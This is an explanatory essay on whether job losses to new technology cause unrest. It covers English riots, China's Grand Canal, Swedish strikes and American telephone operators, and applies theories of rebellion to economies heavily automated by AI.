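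Unemployment figures from 1834 survive for about 600 parishes. Caprettini and Voth put winter unemployment at 7.6% where machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere. These numbers are probably percentage-point rises from summer to winter, because average unemployment in the same data is 6.7% in summer and 12.8% in winter, a rise of 6.1 points. Machines made no difference to summer unemployment, as one would expect if they replaced only winter work. The two-point gap seems small for work that brought in up to half of winter income, but many parishes with no recorded machines probably had some.

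The riots began in Kent in August 1830. Farmers and officials received threatening letters signed by "Captain Swing", a fictitious leader. The riots became the largest wave of unrest in English history, with more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties by 1832, including arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities.

### Counting machines in newspaper advertisements

Nobody took a census of threshing machines, so Caprettini and Voth located them by searching 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers, published between January 1800 and July 1830, for the words "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes. Some offered a farm for sale or rent together with its machine, and others came from manufacturers who named their customers. Caprettini and Voth added the machines mentioned in a series of official farming surveys from the same period.

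Only about 5% of the 9,674 parishes in the study had a recorded machine. Of the parishes with one, 26.1% had at least one riot, compared with 13.6% of the others. The relationship holds after allowing for population density, the share of people working in agriculture, the ratio of men to women, and the distance to the first riot and to the nearest town with a newspaper. Each additional recorded machine is associated with about 0.39 more riots, which is more than the average of 0.31 riots per parish.

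The advertisements missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised a machine in only 36 (11%) of them. Many parishes recorded as having no machines must therefore have had some, so the true difference between parishes with and without machines was probably larger than the measured one.

### Heavy soil as an instrument

This comparison of parishes could also mislead because farmers chose whether to buy a machine. Some may have decided against it because they feared trouble. A farmer in Oxfordshire, for example, had so many labourers to keep busy that he made them dig with spades instead of using a plough. The comparison understates the effect of machines if the most rebellious parishes had few of them for this reason. It could overstate the effect if something else, such as very large farms, encouraged both machines and riots.

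Caprettini and Voth deal with this by using an instrument, something that influenced whether farmers bought machines but did not affect riots in any other way. Their instrument is the share of a parish's land with heavy soil, taken from a modern geological map. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat. British clay soils hold water and are hard to work, so farmers on heavy land grew less wheat and had less use for a machine. The soil long predated the machines, and farmers could not change it out of fear of a riot.

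The method works only if parishes with heavy and light soil were otherwise alike. In these data, heavy soil is unrelated to population density, occupations, spending on poor relief or the share of land under cereals. It is also unrelated to earlier unrest, which Caprettini and Voth measured by reading thousands of newspaper articles and locating 610 cases of arson and 69 attacks on machines between 1758 and 1829. Soil predicted unrest only from 1830, after the machines had spread.

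A parish with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines, on average, than a parish with none, and 0.218 fewer riots. If machines were the only reason for the difference in riots, then each recorded machine led to

0.218/0.034 ≈ 6.4 riots.

### Why the two estimates differ so much

The estimate based on soil is about 16 times the simple one. Caprettini and Voth argue that the simple estimate is too low mainly because farmers avoided machines where they expected protests and because the data on machines are poor.

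The missing machines also inflate the estimate based on soil. If the sources recorded one machine in nine, roughly the rate in the parishes where rioters attacked machines, the real difference between heavy and light soil would be about 0.31 machines instead of 0.034. Dividing 0.218 riots by 0.31 gives about 0.7 riots per real machine, which is much closer to the simple estimate of 0.39.

A bigger difficulty is that 6.4 riots per machine implies more riots than the data contain. The roughly 600 machines in the data would have caused about 3,800 riots, but only about 3,000 are recorded. Allowing for unrecorded machines does not explain the gap, because there would be more machines but proportionally fewer riots per machine, so the implied total would stay the same.

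Chance may explain part of the excess. The margin of error runs from about 3.2 to 9.5 riots per recorded machine, and at 3.2 the machines would account for almost two thirds of all the riots. Soil may also have affected riots other than through machines. The harvest of 1830 was poor, for instance, so parishes that grew a lot of wheat might have had less grain to thresh, and less winter work, even without machines. Riots may also have spread between neighbouring parishes, which tend to have similar soil. The method would then attribute some riots to a parish's own machine when they really began with the machines next door.

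The evidence that threshing machines caused unrest is still strong, since two quite different comparisons point the same way and soil did not predict unrest before the machines came. But the figure of 6.4 is too uncertain to measure how much unrest a machine causes.

### Common land and nearby towns

Machines had a larger effect on unrest where labourers had fewer alternatives. Many had kept a cow or a few sheep on common land until landowners enclosed it as private farmland. Each machine was associated with markedly more riots in districts with above-median enclosure than in districts with less.

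Caprettini and Voth measured each parish's distance to the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres and found that the relationship between machines and riots was about a third as strong in the closer half of parishes as in the more distant half. This was probably because displaced workers could move to a town and find a job.

These results are less certain than the main one. They come from simple comparisons, because soil predicts the use of machines too weakly once the parishes are split into groups. Enclosed parishes may also have differed in other ways, such as having larger farms.

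Labourers had other grievances besides machines. They had suffered from bad weather and competition from Irish immigrants, and the poor relief system was under strain. News of revolutions in France and Belgium may also have encouraged them. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth compares the riots to a wildfire, saying that somebody will always throw a match, so the real question is why the forest was dry.

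### What the Luddites wanted

The most famous machine-breakers, the Luddites, came two decades earlier. Between 1811 and 1816, these textile workers in the Midlands and the north of England destroyed machinery in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. "Luddite" now means anyone who opposes new technology, but historians disagree about how much the Luddites themselves opposed it.

The extent to which machines that replaced workers caused unrest differed by region. In Nottinghamshire, the Luddites broke stocking frames, knitting machines that dated from 1589 and that they used themselves. They mostly chose frames belonging to employers who cut pay, hired untrained workers or made cheap stockings by sewing together pieces of wide cloth. In Yorkshire, the croppers, skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth by hand, attacked machines that did the same job. In Lancashire, crowds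 attacked factories with power looms, but they also rioted over food prices.

The historian Eric Hobsbawm described some machine-breaking as "collective bargaining by riot" in *The Machine Breakers* (1952). Workers had no legal unions, and destroying an employer's property was one of their few ways to pressure him. Hobsbawm's description fits Nottinghamshire well but Yorkshire less well, because the croppers could not have kept their trade by winning better terms from employers who no longer needed them.

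The timing of the Luddite riots also suggests other causes. Britain was at war with France, restrictions on trade had closed export markets, and bread was very expensive in 1812. The economic historians Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth suggest that the riots had many causes besides mechanisation. So although the Luddite riots are much better known than the Swing riots, they are weaker evidence that displacement leads to unrest.

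### The decline of China's Grand Canal

Large numbers of workers can also lose their jobs to a cheaper method rather than a machine. For centuries, the Chinese government shipped grain from the south to Beijing on the Grand Canal. The boats also carried duty-free goods, and the traffic supported sailors, dockworkers, boatbuilders and innkeepers. After floods damaged the canal in 1825, the government tried sending grain by sea. Supporters of the sea route argued that it was faster and cheaper and needed less labour, while opponents warned that ending canal transport would cause disorder.

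Cao and Chen (2021), in *Rebel on the Canal*, tested whether the opponents were right by using Qing court records to count new rebellions in 575 counties between 1650 and 1911. After 1826, the 73 counties on the canal had about 0.038 more rebellions a year per million people than if they had followed the same trend as other counties. This is one extra rebellion about every 26 years for each million people, and it equals 117% of the average rate for all counties over the whole period.

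The choice of 1826 is debatable because the canal reopened a year later. Grain shipments continued, with interruptions, until 1855, and the government did not officially close the canal until 1901. Cao and Chen argue that the successful trial of the sea route showed merchants and officials that the canal had no secure future, and traffic did decline afterwards. Unrest moved roughly opposite to traffic. It rose in the first decade, fell as shipping recovered, and rose again in the late 1840s as the government moved towards closing the canal.

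North China was becoming more violent anyway in this period. Across all the counties in the study, new rebellions rose from 1.35 a year before 1825 to 10.55 a year afterwards, so the canal explains only part of the increase. But several tests suggest that it does explain part:

- The increase along the canal came entirely from its northern section, which silted up. The southern section stayed in use and did not become more rebellious.
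- Counties along the Yangtze, the Yellow River, the coast and the main courier roads had no similar increase.
- The result holds if Cao and Chen leave out counties affected by the Taiping Rebellion, a huge civil war that began in 1851.

It is less certain that the rebels were the people who had lost their jobs. The canal's decline also hurt trade in general, and the number of market towns along it grew more slowly. Cao and Chen found a larger effect far from the Yangtze, where boatmen had less chance of finding other work on the water, but the estimates are too imprecise to be conclusive. Historians provide more direct support, describing unemployed canal workers who joined rebel groups and criminal gangs. The boatmen's association, which once had over 50,000 registered members, was the main forerunner of Shanghai's Green Gang.

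The people who lost their jobs on the canal, like the threshers, had depended on one kind of work that employed many people in the same area, and they lost it without compensation. But the canal's decline also made whole towns poorer. The population of Linqing, a trading city on the northern section, fell from over 200,000 in the late eighteenth century to under 50,000 by the early twentieth. Farmers who bought threshing machines, by contrast, became richer and could in principle have compensated their workers.

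### Electrification and strikes in Sweden

New technology can also lead to conflict by making workers more valuable. In the early twentieth century, the Swedish state built large hydroelectric plants at Olidan in the west and Älvkarleby in the east, and a power line connecting them. Parishes between the two got early access to electricity because of their location, a difference in geography like the light or heavy soil of English parishes. In *More Power to the People*, Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo compared 192 of these parishes with the rest of the country.

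Access to the line increased the number of strikes by about 11%. Almost all of the increase came from offensive strikes, for higher pay, which rose by about 10%. Defensive strikes, against pay cuts or layoffs, rose by about 3% and were much less common to begin with. In records of more than 5,000 strikes between 1891 and 1920, Molinder and colleagues could identify only two whose declared aim was to block new technology.

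Electric motors replaced some workers, especially on farms, where they took over threshing, cleaning and crushing grain. The share of people in agriculture fell by about 2.3 percentage points in the parishes with access to electricity. But the total labour force grew by about 11%, as small factories opened in places that had lacked a reliable source of power. The increase in strikes came from industry and services, where employers needed more workers. Agricultural workers, who had more reason to fear for their jobs, did not strike significantly more.

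The farm workers may still have been discontented. They had no lasting national union until 1918, and workers gain little by striking when their employer no longer needs them. Strikes are therefore a poor measure of discontent among people who are losing their jobs, and a better measure of bargaining power. Most strikes that followed electrification were attempts to get a share of its gains.

### Telephone operators

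In 1920, connecting telephone calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for young American women. AT&T, their main employer, was also the largest employer in the country. Over the next two decades, it installed mechanical switches and dial telephones in more than half of the national network, one city at a time. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) found that the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50% to 80% as soon as a city changed over, and never recovered.

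Women who entered the labour market after the change were just as likely to have a job as before. They worked as typists, secretaries and waitresses instead, for similar or slightly lower pay. But the existing operators lost out. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees to follow them from one census to the next, because many women changed their surnames when they married. Ten years later, operators in cities with mechanical switching were less likely to be working than similar women elsewhere, and those who still worked were more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation.

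Nothing like the Swing riots followed. The operators knew how to organise, since thousands of them in New England had gone on strike in April 1919 and won higher pay. But Feigenbaum and Gross studied employment, not protest, so their results cannot show why the operators did not revolt against the switches.

Several differences from the threshers probably mattered. Operators made up about 2% of employed women, whereas farm labourers were the largest group of workers in most English counties. Many operators were young and expected to leave within a few years, and AT&T spread the change over two decades. Most importantly, other employers wanted the same kind of worker. But in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, new jobs did not fully replace the ones young women lost, and there was still no machine-breaking.

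Displacement harmed the operators even though they did not riot, so a government cannot take a lack of unrest as evidence that displaced workers are fine.

### Famous riots are a selected sample

People remember the Luddites and Captain Swing because they rioted. Workers who lost their jobs without rioting are less likely to appear in history books, so a list of famous cases makes displacement seem more likely to cause unrest than it is. Molinder and colleagues raise this problem when they ask how typical machine-breaking was of workers' responses to new technology.

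American farming is a much larger case than any of the riots. It employed about 40% of the country's workers around 1900 and about 2% a century later, and tractors and harvesters were a major reason for the decline. Some farm protests during this time were violent, but most were about debts and crop prices, and there was no sustained campaign against the machines. The decline took several generations, and for most of that time factories and offices were hiring.

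Even during the Swing riots, nearly three quarters of the parishes with a recorded threshing machine had no riot. Caprettini and Voth write that unrest caused by technological unemployment has been rare so far, but they warn that it could become more common if many jobs disappear quickly in the same region.

Comparing parishes or counties shows that machines helped to determine where people rioted in 1830, but not how often machines lead to riots in general, because researchers chose that episode knowing that riots had occurred. Estimating how often they do would require a list of all large displacements of workers, compiled without regard to whether unrest followed. The list would also have to include small acts of resistance, such as anonymous threats and minor sabotage, which often leave no record.

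### What followed the riots

The authorities first responded to both English movements with repression. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, the government sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites, and in January 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 men. After the army put down the Swing riots, a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The government commuted most of them, but it hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia.

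The rioters may still have slowed automation. According to the working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines*, areas affected by the Swing riots adopted new technology and registered patents more slowly for decades afterwards. This result does not appear in the published article, so it deserves less weight than the findings on machines and riots. However, Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé reached a similar conclusion in *Captain Swing* (1969). They thought the farm labourers had been the most successful machine-breakers of the nineteenth century because threshing machines did not return on the same scale.

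Slower adoption of machines in one area does not necessarily mean less investment in the country as a whole. In 1816, Luddites destroyed more than 50 lace-making machines at John Heathcoat's factory in Loughborough. Heathcoat moved his business to Tiverton in Devon, over 200 kilometres away, and went on making lace by machine. Some of the workers followed him. Farmers could not move their land, which may be one reason the Swing rioters had a more lasting effect.

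Unrest also changed politics. The main issue in Britain's 1831 general election was whether to reform Parliament. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck, in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), studied 244 English constituencies and found that candidates who favoured reform won a larger share of the seats where more Swing riots had occurred within 10 kilometres. They conclude that voters who had seen the violence first-hand supported reform because they feared something worse. The reformers won the election, and the Great Reform Act became law in 1832.

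The riots were only one source of pressure for reform, and most of the others had nothing to do with machines. The Act gave the vote mainly to men with some property, so the farm labourers still could not vote. In 1834 the reformed Parliament passed a new Poor Law, which was meant to deny able-bodied people help unless they entered a workhouse.

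## When does losing work lead to revolt?

Machines took work from English threshers in 1830 and from American telephone operators a century later, but only the threshers rioted. Theories of rebellion explain such differences by how far people's lives fall short of what they expected, what else they could do, whether they can organise, and what they can force their rulers to give them. Some of these theories imply that a highly automated economy would be unstable, while others imply that it would contain many angry people who could do little about it.

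### Disappointed expectations

The political scientist Ted Gurr argued in *Why Men Rebel* (1970) that people rebel because of relative deprivation, the gap between what they have and what they think they deserve. On this theory, an accountant whose income falls from 80,000 to 50,000 may be angrier than a cleaner who has always earned 25,000. The gap can also widen while incomes are steady, if people come to expect more. Someone who believed Musk's promise of a universal high income might feel cheated by a benefit that only replaced their old wage.

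Anger may take time to appear. In *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development*, Hirschman and Rothschild compare a growing economy to a traffic jam in a two-lane tunnel. When the next lane starts to move, drivers who are still stuck feel better at first, because they expect their own lane to move soon. If it doesn't, they become furious. People might likewise tolerate fortunes made from AI for some years as a sign that they will gain too, so calm early in the transition would be weak evidence of calm later.

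Relative deprivation alone doesn't explain revolt well, because far more people are disappointed than rebel. What people think they deserve is also hard to measure, and researchers may be tempted to infer it from the riots they are trying to explain. Gurr himself thought that anger leads to violence only if people consider violence justified and the government lacks overwhelming force.

### Growth that is too fast

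The economist Mancur Olson disputed the assumption, often made by governments, that prosperity makes countries stable. His *Rapid Economic Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (1963) argued that fast growth can make many people poorer for a time. The American Interest's *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (2006) gives three reasons from his article. Fast growth requires a lot of investment, which has to come out of current consumption. Prices often rise faster than wages. The gains may also go to so few people that the typical income falls while the average rises. For example, if the incomes of five households change from 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 to 8, 16, 24, 42 and 160, the average rises from 40 to 50 but the middle income falls from 30 to 24.

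Olson also expected unrest among people who gained from growth. A craftsman who loses his trade loses his place in society, but a newly rich manufacturer may also resent an old order in which he has money but no status or political power. Olson's examples included Russia, which industrialised quickly before 1917, and Cuba, which had made great progress before Castro's revolution. He also cited Czechoslovakia, but critics pointed out that some of the Communist votes he counted came from elections in the 1950s that the Communists controlled. He did not claim that growth alone could explain instability.

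A few striking cases cannot show that fast growth leads to revolution, since many fast-growing countries had none. Japan and West Germany grew very fast after 1945 and were stable, which The American Interest attributes to clear rules. Their wages also rose quickly, so the typical household gained. *Does Economic Growth Lead to Political Stability?* (Paldam 1998) contrasts Olson's view with the opposite hypothesis, that higher incomes make people approve of their government. Both could be right if the effect depends on who gets the income. The AI scenarios with growth of 18% a year and collapsing wages are an extreme version of what Olson feared.

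### Low wages and the cost of joining in

People who rebel give up time they could have spent earning a wage. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) therefore expects revolts when rebels would lose little in wages, as in a recession. But a recession also leaves them less to seize. *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals* (Dal Bó and Dal Bó, 2008) considers both effects together.

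In their model, people can work or they can live by taking what others produce, as a thief or a guerrilla does. They switch from work to taking until both pay the same, which happens when

A = wLₐ/(rK + wL).

Here A is the share of all income that the takers seize, Lₐ is the number of takers, L is the whole labour force, w is the wage, K is capital and r is what a unit of capital earns. The denominator is what the economy would earn if everyone worked. The wage therefore matters only relative to everything there is to take.

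Suppose takers interfere with one another, so that 1% of the labour force can seize 1% of income but seizing 2% takes 4% of the labour force. The model then gives these results.

| Wages as a share of income if everyone worked | Share of labour force that lives by taking | Share of income seized |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 11.1% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 25.0% | 5.0% |

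In the model, the number of takers quadruples when wages' share of income falls from 60% to 30%. This can happen even if wages are rising, as long as capital income rises faster. Consistent with the model, Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas found that conflict in Colombia increased when coffee prices fell, hurting an industry that employs many people, and when oil prices rose, enriching one that employs few.

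In the model, a wage subsidy reduces conflict because only workers get it, while an equal payment to everyone does not because people who steal get it too. A basic income that people lose if convicted of stealing might work like a wage subsidy, but the model does not include police.

The argument depends on conflict being more labour-intensive than the rest of the economy. That is true of a guerrilla army, but it would be less true of rebels who used drones and automated cyberattacks, so cheap labour would not help them much. A data centre is also harder to steal from than an oil pipeline, though a group could threaten to destroy it unless the owner paid.

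### Leaving, protesting and organising

Unhappy people can also leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman called this "exit" and called complaining or protesting "voice". Exit can weaken voice. When lorries began to compete with Nigeria's state railways, the customers most likely to demand better service switched to lorries, and the railways stayed bad. Hirschman later acknowledged that exit can also encourage voice. In 1989 the flight of thousands of East Germans to the West helped start the protests that brought down their government.

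Displaced workers have usually been able to find work elsewhere. Threshing machines, for example, caused less unrest near manufacturing towns, where workers could find other jobs. If AI could do most jobs in every town, workers would have nowhere to go and could only voice their demands. Threatening to resign would give them no leverage, since an employer loses nothing when a worker it no longer needs leaves. Owners would still have a way out as long as they could move their capital abroad.

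Voice requires people to act together, which is difficult even when they all want the same thing. Suppose a revolt would give each of a million displaced workers 10,000, and one more participant raises its chance of success by one in a million. Joining is then worth one cent to that person, who risks prison and would receive the 10,000 anyway if the others succeeded. Olson made this problem famous in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Rosser notes in *The rise and decline of Mancur Olson's view* that the conflict between individual and group interests increases with the size of the group. Small groups find it easier to act together, as do organisations that can reward members or shame those who stay at home.

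Revolts happen partly because people are more willing to join once others have. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a crowd of 100 in which one person will riot alone, a second will join if one other person is rioting, a third if two are, and so on. All 100 end up rioting. If the second person instead waits for two others, nobody joins the first. The two crowds are almost equally angry, so the same job losses could set off a riot in one town but not in another.

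It is unclear whether automation makes organising harder. Farm labourers lived in the same villages, whereas former office workers may be scattered across a country and know each other only online. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects displaced professionals to organise better than workers displaced by machines in the past, and cites the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. They won such rules, but the studios still needed writers, so their success is weak evidence that workers whose labour is no longer needed could do the same.

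### Too many would-be leaders

For Peter Turchin, who applies mathematical models to history, popular misery is not enough for a revolt. It also takes frustrated members of the elite to lead it. Building on work by the sociologist Jack Goldstone, he measures the pressure for instability as

Ψ = M × E × F,

where M is the discontent of ordinary people, E is competition within the elite and F is the financial distress of the state. Turchin compares elite competition to a game of musical chairs in which the number of players grows but the number of chairs does not. With ten chairs, 11 players produce one loser and 20 players produce ten.

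AI could remove elite positions by doing the work of junior lawyers, analysts and programmers, leaving many ambitious graduates with debts and no career. But Ψ is the product of discontent, elite competition and fiscal distress, so the state's finances matter just as much. If discontent and elite competition both doubled, but taxes on a booming automated economy cut fiscal distress to a quarter, Ψ would not change.

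Turchin's reputation rests largely on a forecast published in *Nature* in 2010 that instability in the United States would peak around 2020. The mass protests of 2020 and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 fit the forecast, but one success is not much evidence, and a pandemic that Turchin had not predicted contributed to the unrest. His count of American political violence has peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970 but none around 1820, when a regular 50-year cycle would require one. That is a small number of cycles from which to infer a law. His measures are also indirect. For example, he uses the cost of studying at Yale relative to a factory worker's wage as a sign of competition within the elite. Researchers who choose such measures when they already know the dates of the upheavals can easily find a pattern that is not there.

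### When revolution would pay

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson modeled what the poor would gain from a revolution and what the rich would offer to prevent one. They introduced the model in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). The version below is from Acemoglu's *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (2024).

A rich minority governs and receives a share θ of all income. A revolution would destroy a share μ of output for good, and the poor would divide the rest among themselves. The poor now share 1 − θ of output and would then share 1 − μ. The same number of people share it in both cases, so they gain from a revolution if

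θ > μ.

Suppose that income averages 100 per person, a tenth of the people are rich, and a revolution would destroy half of output.

| Share of income that goes to the rich | Income of a poor person now | After a revolution |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| 70% | 33.3 | 55.6 |

When θ rises from 0.4 to 0.7, it passes μ and revolution becomes worthwhile for the poor. The rich would lose everything in a revolution, so they then have a strong reason to offer the poor money.

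In most years the poor cannot organise, so the rich have no reason to pay them. Suppose the rich accept a 50% tax whenever the poor do threaten them. After some waste in collecting the tax, each poor person gains 30, for an income of 63.3. This is more than the 55.6 they would get from a revolution, but the offer is better only if the payments continue. If next year's income counts for 95% as much as this year's, the offer has the following average value.

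| Chance of a threat in any year | Average income of a poor person who accepts | Better than a revolution? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63.3 | Yes |
| 75% | 56.2 | Yes |
| 50% | 49.1 | No |
| 10% | 37.7 | No |

A rare threat of revolt is therefore more dangerous to the rich than a constant one. If the poor can organise only one year in ten, they know the rich will soon stop paying them, so they should revolt while they can. The rich could promise to keep paying in the other years, and fear of a later revolt would make them keep part of that promise, but not all of it.

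Nineteenth-century British politics fits this logic. Prime Minister Earl Grey told Parliament in 1831, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." In the 1850s, when there was less unrest, Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the vote further, but the House of Commons saw no need. It agreed to an extension in 1867, after a sharp economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park.

### Sharing power, or refusing to

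The rich can stop a payment more easily than they can take back the right to vote. If they let everyone vote, the poor majority can set the tax at 50% every year, and each poor person can count on 63.3. Democracy is therefore one way for rulers to make a binding promise. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awarded that year's economics prize to Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson, describes the inability to make such promises as a reason why harmful institutions last.

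Germany had the strongest socialist party in Europe but built a welfare state before it became a democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that German workers were so well organised that the threat of revolt never went away, so workers could trust their rulers to keep paying. South Korea and Taiwan, which feared communist uprisings after the Second World War, redistributed land instead, including half of all farmland in South Korea. Land gave farmers an income that did not depend on a yearly decision by the government, and neither country became a democracy until decades later.

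The rich can also use force. In the example, democracy would cost each rich person about 303 a year out of an income of 700, while repression costs something only in years when there is a threat. If there is a threat one year in ten, repression would be cheaper even if it took a rich person's entire income that year. More inequality makes democracy more expensive for the rich, so Acemoglu expects democracy to emerge mainly in societies that are neither very equal nor very unequal. The model assumes that repression always works, but rulers who doubt that their soldiers will shoot have more reason to share power.

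Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested the theory by using revolutions in neighbouring countries to measure how threatened European governments felt between 1820 and 1938. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, they report strong support for the idea that such threats led to wider voting rights. But a revolution next door can also spread democratic ideas, which might have led to reform even if governments weren't afraid. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* acknowledges that many large demonstrations produced no obvious reform. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) also notes that Acemoglu and Robinson had to correct the main proposition of their original paper on the theory. In Acemoglu's current version, under a middle range of conditions, the rich sometimes gamble on not reforming, and sometimes lose.

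### What automation does to the model

If workers own nothing and the rich own all the machines, θ is the share of income that does not go to labour. In the earlier breakaway example, automation starts to pay for itself when owners receive 60% of output. A revolution that destroyed less than 60% of output would then be worthwhile for everyone else. Real workers own houses and pensions, so θ is lower than capital's share of income, but automation would probably raise θ.

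The share of output that a revolution destroys, μ, may rise too. Peasants who seized a field in 1917 could farm it the next spring, but a crowd that seized a data centre would need electricity, technicians and new chips from abroad, and the owners might be able to disable the machines remotely. If a revolution would destroy 80% of output, the poor would gain nothing from one even if the rich received 70% of income. They could still threaten sabotage, but carrying it out would destroy what they hoped to live on. Machines that could repair and replace themselves would lower μ and make revolution more attractive.

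Automation also weakens the threats workers can make short of revolution. Strikes work best when employers need more workers, as in Sweden during electrification. Workers who cannot strike threaten their rulers less often, which in the model makes promises of future payments less credible.

Repression, meanwhile, may become easier. In February 1917, soldiers sent to suppress demonstrations in Petrograd joined them instead, and the tsar fell within days. A government using drones and automated surveillance would depend on far fewer people who might side with the crowd than one relying on an army, so control of the software would matter more than the loyalty of soldiers.

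People may therefore become more aggrieved as they lose leverage. If so, the risk of revolt might be highest partway through the transition, when many people have lost work but employers and armies still need the rest. People who foresaw losing their leverage would have a reason to use it early. In the scenario where full automation takes five years and wages begin to collapse in the third year, they would have very little time to do so.

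Most rich countries are already democracies, where displaced workers can vote for redistribution without rebelling. But money can also buy political power. In another model by Acemoglu and Robinson, a small elite spends money on lobbying, bribery or private force. When citizens gain more formal power, such as the right to vote, the elite spends just enough to cancel it out. It also spends more when control of the economy is worth more, and control of an AI economy might be worth a great deal. If democratic institutions limit what money can buy, however, citizens win more often in the model than they would under a dictatorship.

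### Would rulers still need their people?

A more radical argument is that rulers treat their people well because they need them. Industrial states needed educated workers, taxpayers and large armies, so they built schools and hospitals and gave in to some demands. Once AI can produce goods, generate revenue and fight wars, a government would lose little by neglecting its citizens. In the United States, for example, payroll taxes alone supply about a third of federal revenue, and they would disappear along with wages. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar process in a 2025 paper on "gradual disempowerment", in which institutions slowly stop serving people they no longer depend on. In their account, AI-equipped security forces would contain any revolt.

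Jedlička replies that such accounts treat people as onlookers. He argues that machines have repeatedly provoked organised resistance, and that the mere expectation of powerful AI could cause conflict before the technology arrives. He imagines a conflict between a bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies and a movement of those who have lost theirs. The accounts he criticises do omit the possibility of early resistance, which is a serious gap. His historical examples support him less, because the British army defeated both the Luddites and the Swing rioters.

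Another reply is that democracies already spend heavily on people whose work they do not need. Many democracies spend more public money on pensions than on schools, because pensioners vote and everyone else expects to grow old. This precedent is encouraging but not conclusive, since pensions still depend on workers who pay for them and could refuse to.

Oil states are a closer comparison, because their governments can fund themselves from revenue that requires few workers. Saudi Arabia gives its citizens generous benefits and very little say in government. Norway stayed a democracy, but it had been one for decades before it found oil. This suggests institutions can survive the loss of their economic basis if they are already strong, although Norway still needs its citizens to do most of its work.

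*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes replacing the lost leverage directly, with something like the switches that Trammell and Ho describe. Each citizen would have a unique key to a portion of the country's computing power, which only that citizen could activate or lease to others. In the Acemoglu–Robinson model, this would make the threat permanent and so make other promises credible. It would work only as long as nobody could build new data centres without such locks.

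### Blocking the machines

Rulers who fear unrest can also block labour-saving machines. Carl Benedikt Frey's *The Technology Trap* (2019) argues that this was common before the industrial revolution. Elizabeth I is said to have refused a patent for the stocking frame, which Luddites later broke, because it would turn her subjects into beggars. That story may be embellished, but several European cities did ban a loom that wove many ribbons at once. Rulers gained little from cheaper stockings and ribbons, while a riot might cost them their throne. Economies therefore stayed poor partly because rulers had no interest in allowing labour-saving machines.

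In Frey's account, Britain escaped the trap when merchants and manufacturers gained political influence and the government came to see falling behind foreign rivals as more dangerous than riots. He warns that the trap could return if voters who lose out from automation elect governments that restrict it.

Displaced workers' loss of leverage makes revolt less likely to succeed. It would also weaken the trap, because rulers with less to fear from these workers have less reason to block AI. Military rivalry gives rulers another reason to allow it. Elected politicians have more to fear from displaced workers, whose votes count as much as anyone else's.

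The expectation of a ban can reduce investment even if the ban never happens. Suppose a data centre costs 100 and would earn 15 a year for ten years. Investors who expect to keep it running for all ten years expect to receive 150. If they expect a ban after five years, they expect only 75 and won't build it, however much saving is available.

### Observations that would separate the theories

Most of these theories predict more unrest when many people lose work quickly, so a general rise in unrest would not help to choose between them. They differ over who rebels, where, and what makes the rebels stop.

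| Theory | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Relative deprivation | People who fell far from good jobs rebel more than people who were always poor |
| Olson on fast growth | Some of the newly rich rebel too, and slower change of the same size causes less unrest |
| Low wages | Conflict rises whenever capital income outgrows wages, even if wages are rising |
| Exit and voice | Unrest is concentrated where people cannot move or change occupation |
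| Collective action | Unrest follows existing unions and close-knit communities more than the size of the losses |
| Surplus elites | Unemployed graduates lead the unrest, and it is worst where the state is short of money |
| Acemoglu and Robinson | Governments make concessions during unrest and withdraw them when it fades |

If a government gave unconditional payments to displaced workers in some regions and subsidised wages in others, Dal Bó and Dal Bó would expect only the subsidies to reduce conflict. Gurr would predict that either policy would reduce it if it brought people closer to the life they had expected. Unrest that spread among displaced professionals with large savings would count against low wages as the main cause, because these people could live on their savings without rebelling.

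One could test the argument about leverage by comparing two occupations that have lost equally large shares of their jobs to AI, where employers still need the remaining workers in the first but not in the second. If both groups protest but only the first wins concessions, the second group is angry but lacks leverage. If the second group is quiet, the result would be harder to interpret, since its members may be content or may have learned that protest achieves nothing.

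## Is automation causing political unrest now?

Industrial robots offer the longest record of how modern automation affects politics. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that each additional robot per thousand workers lowered the share of Americans in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. Crowds did not break these robots, and several researchers have instead studied whether people in the affected areas voted for more radical politicians.

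### Robots and the 2016 election

Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen asked in *Political Machinery* (2018) whether robots helped Donald Trump win the presidency. There are no counts of robots for each American town, so they estimated each area's exposure from the industries it specialised in. For example, if carmakers added 40 robots per thousand workers and other employers added one per thousand, an area where a fifth of workers make cars would have an exposure of 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 1 = 8.8 robots per thousand workers, compared with 1 in an area without a car plant.

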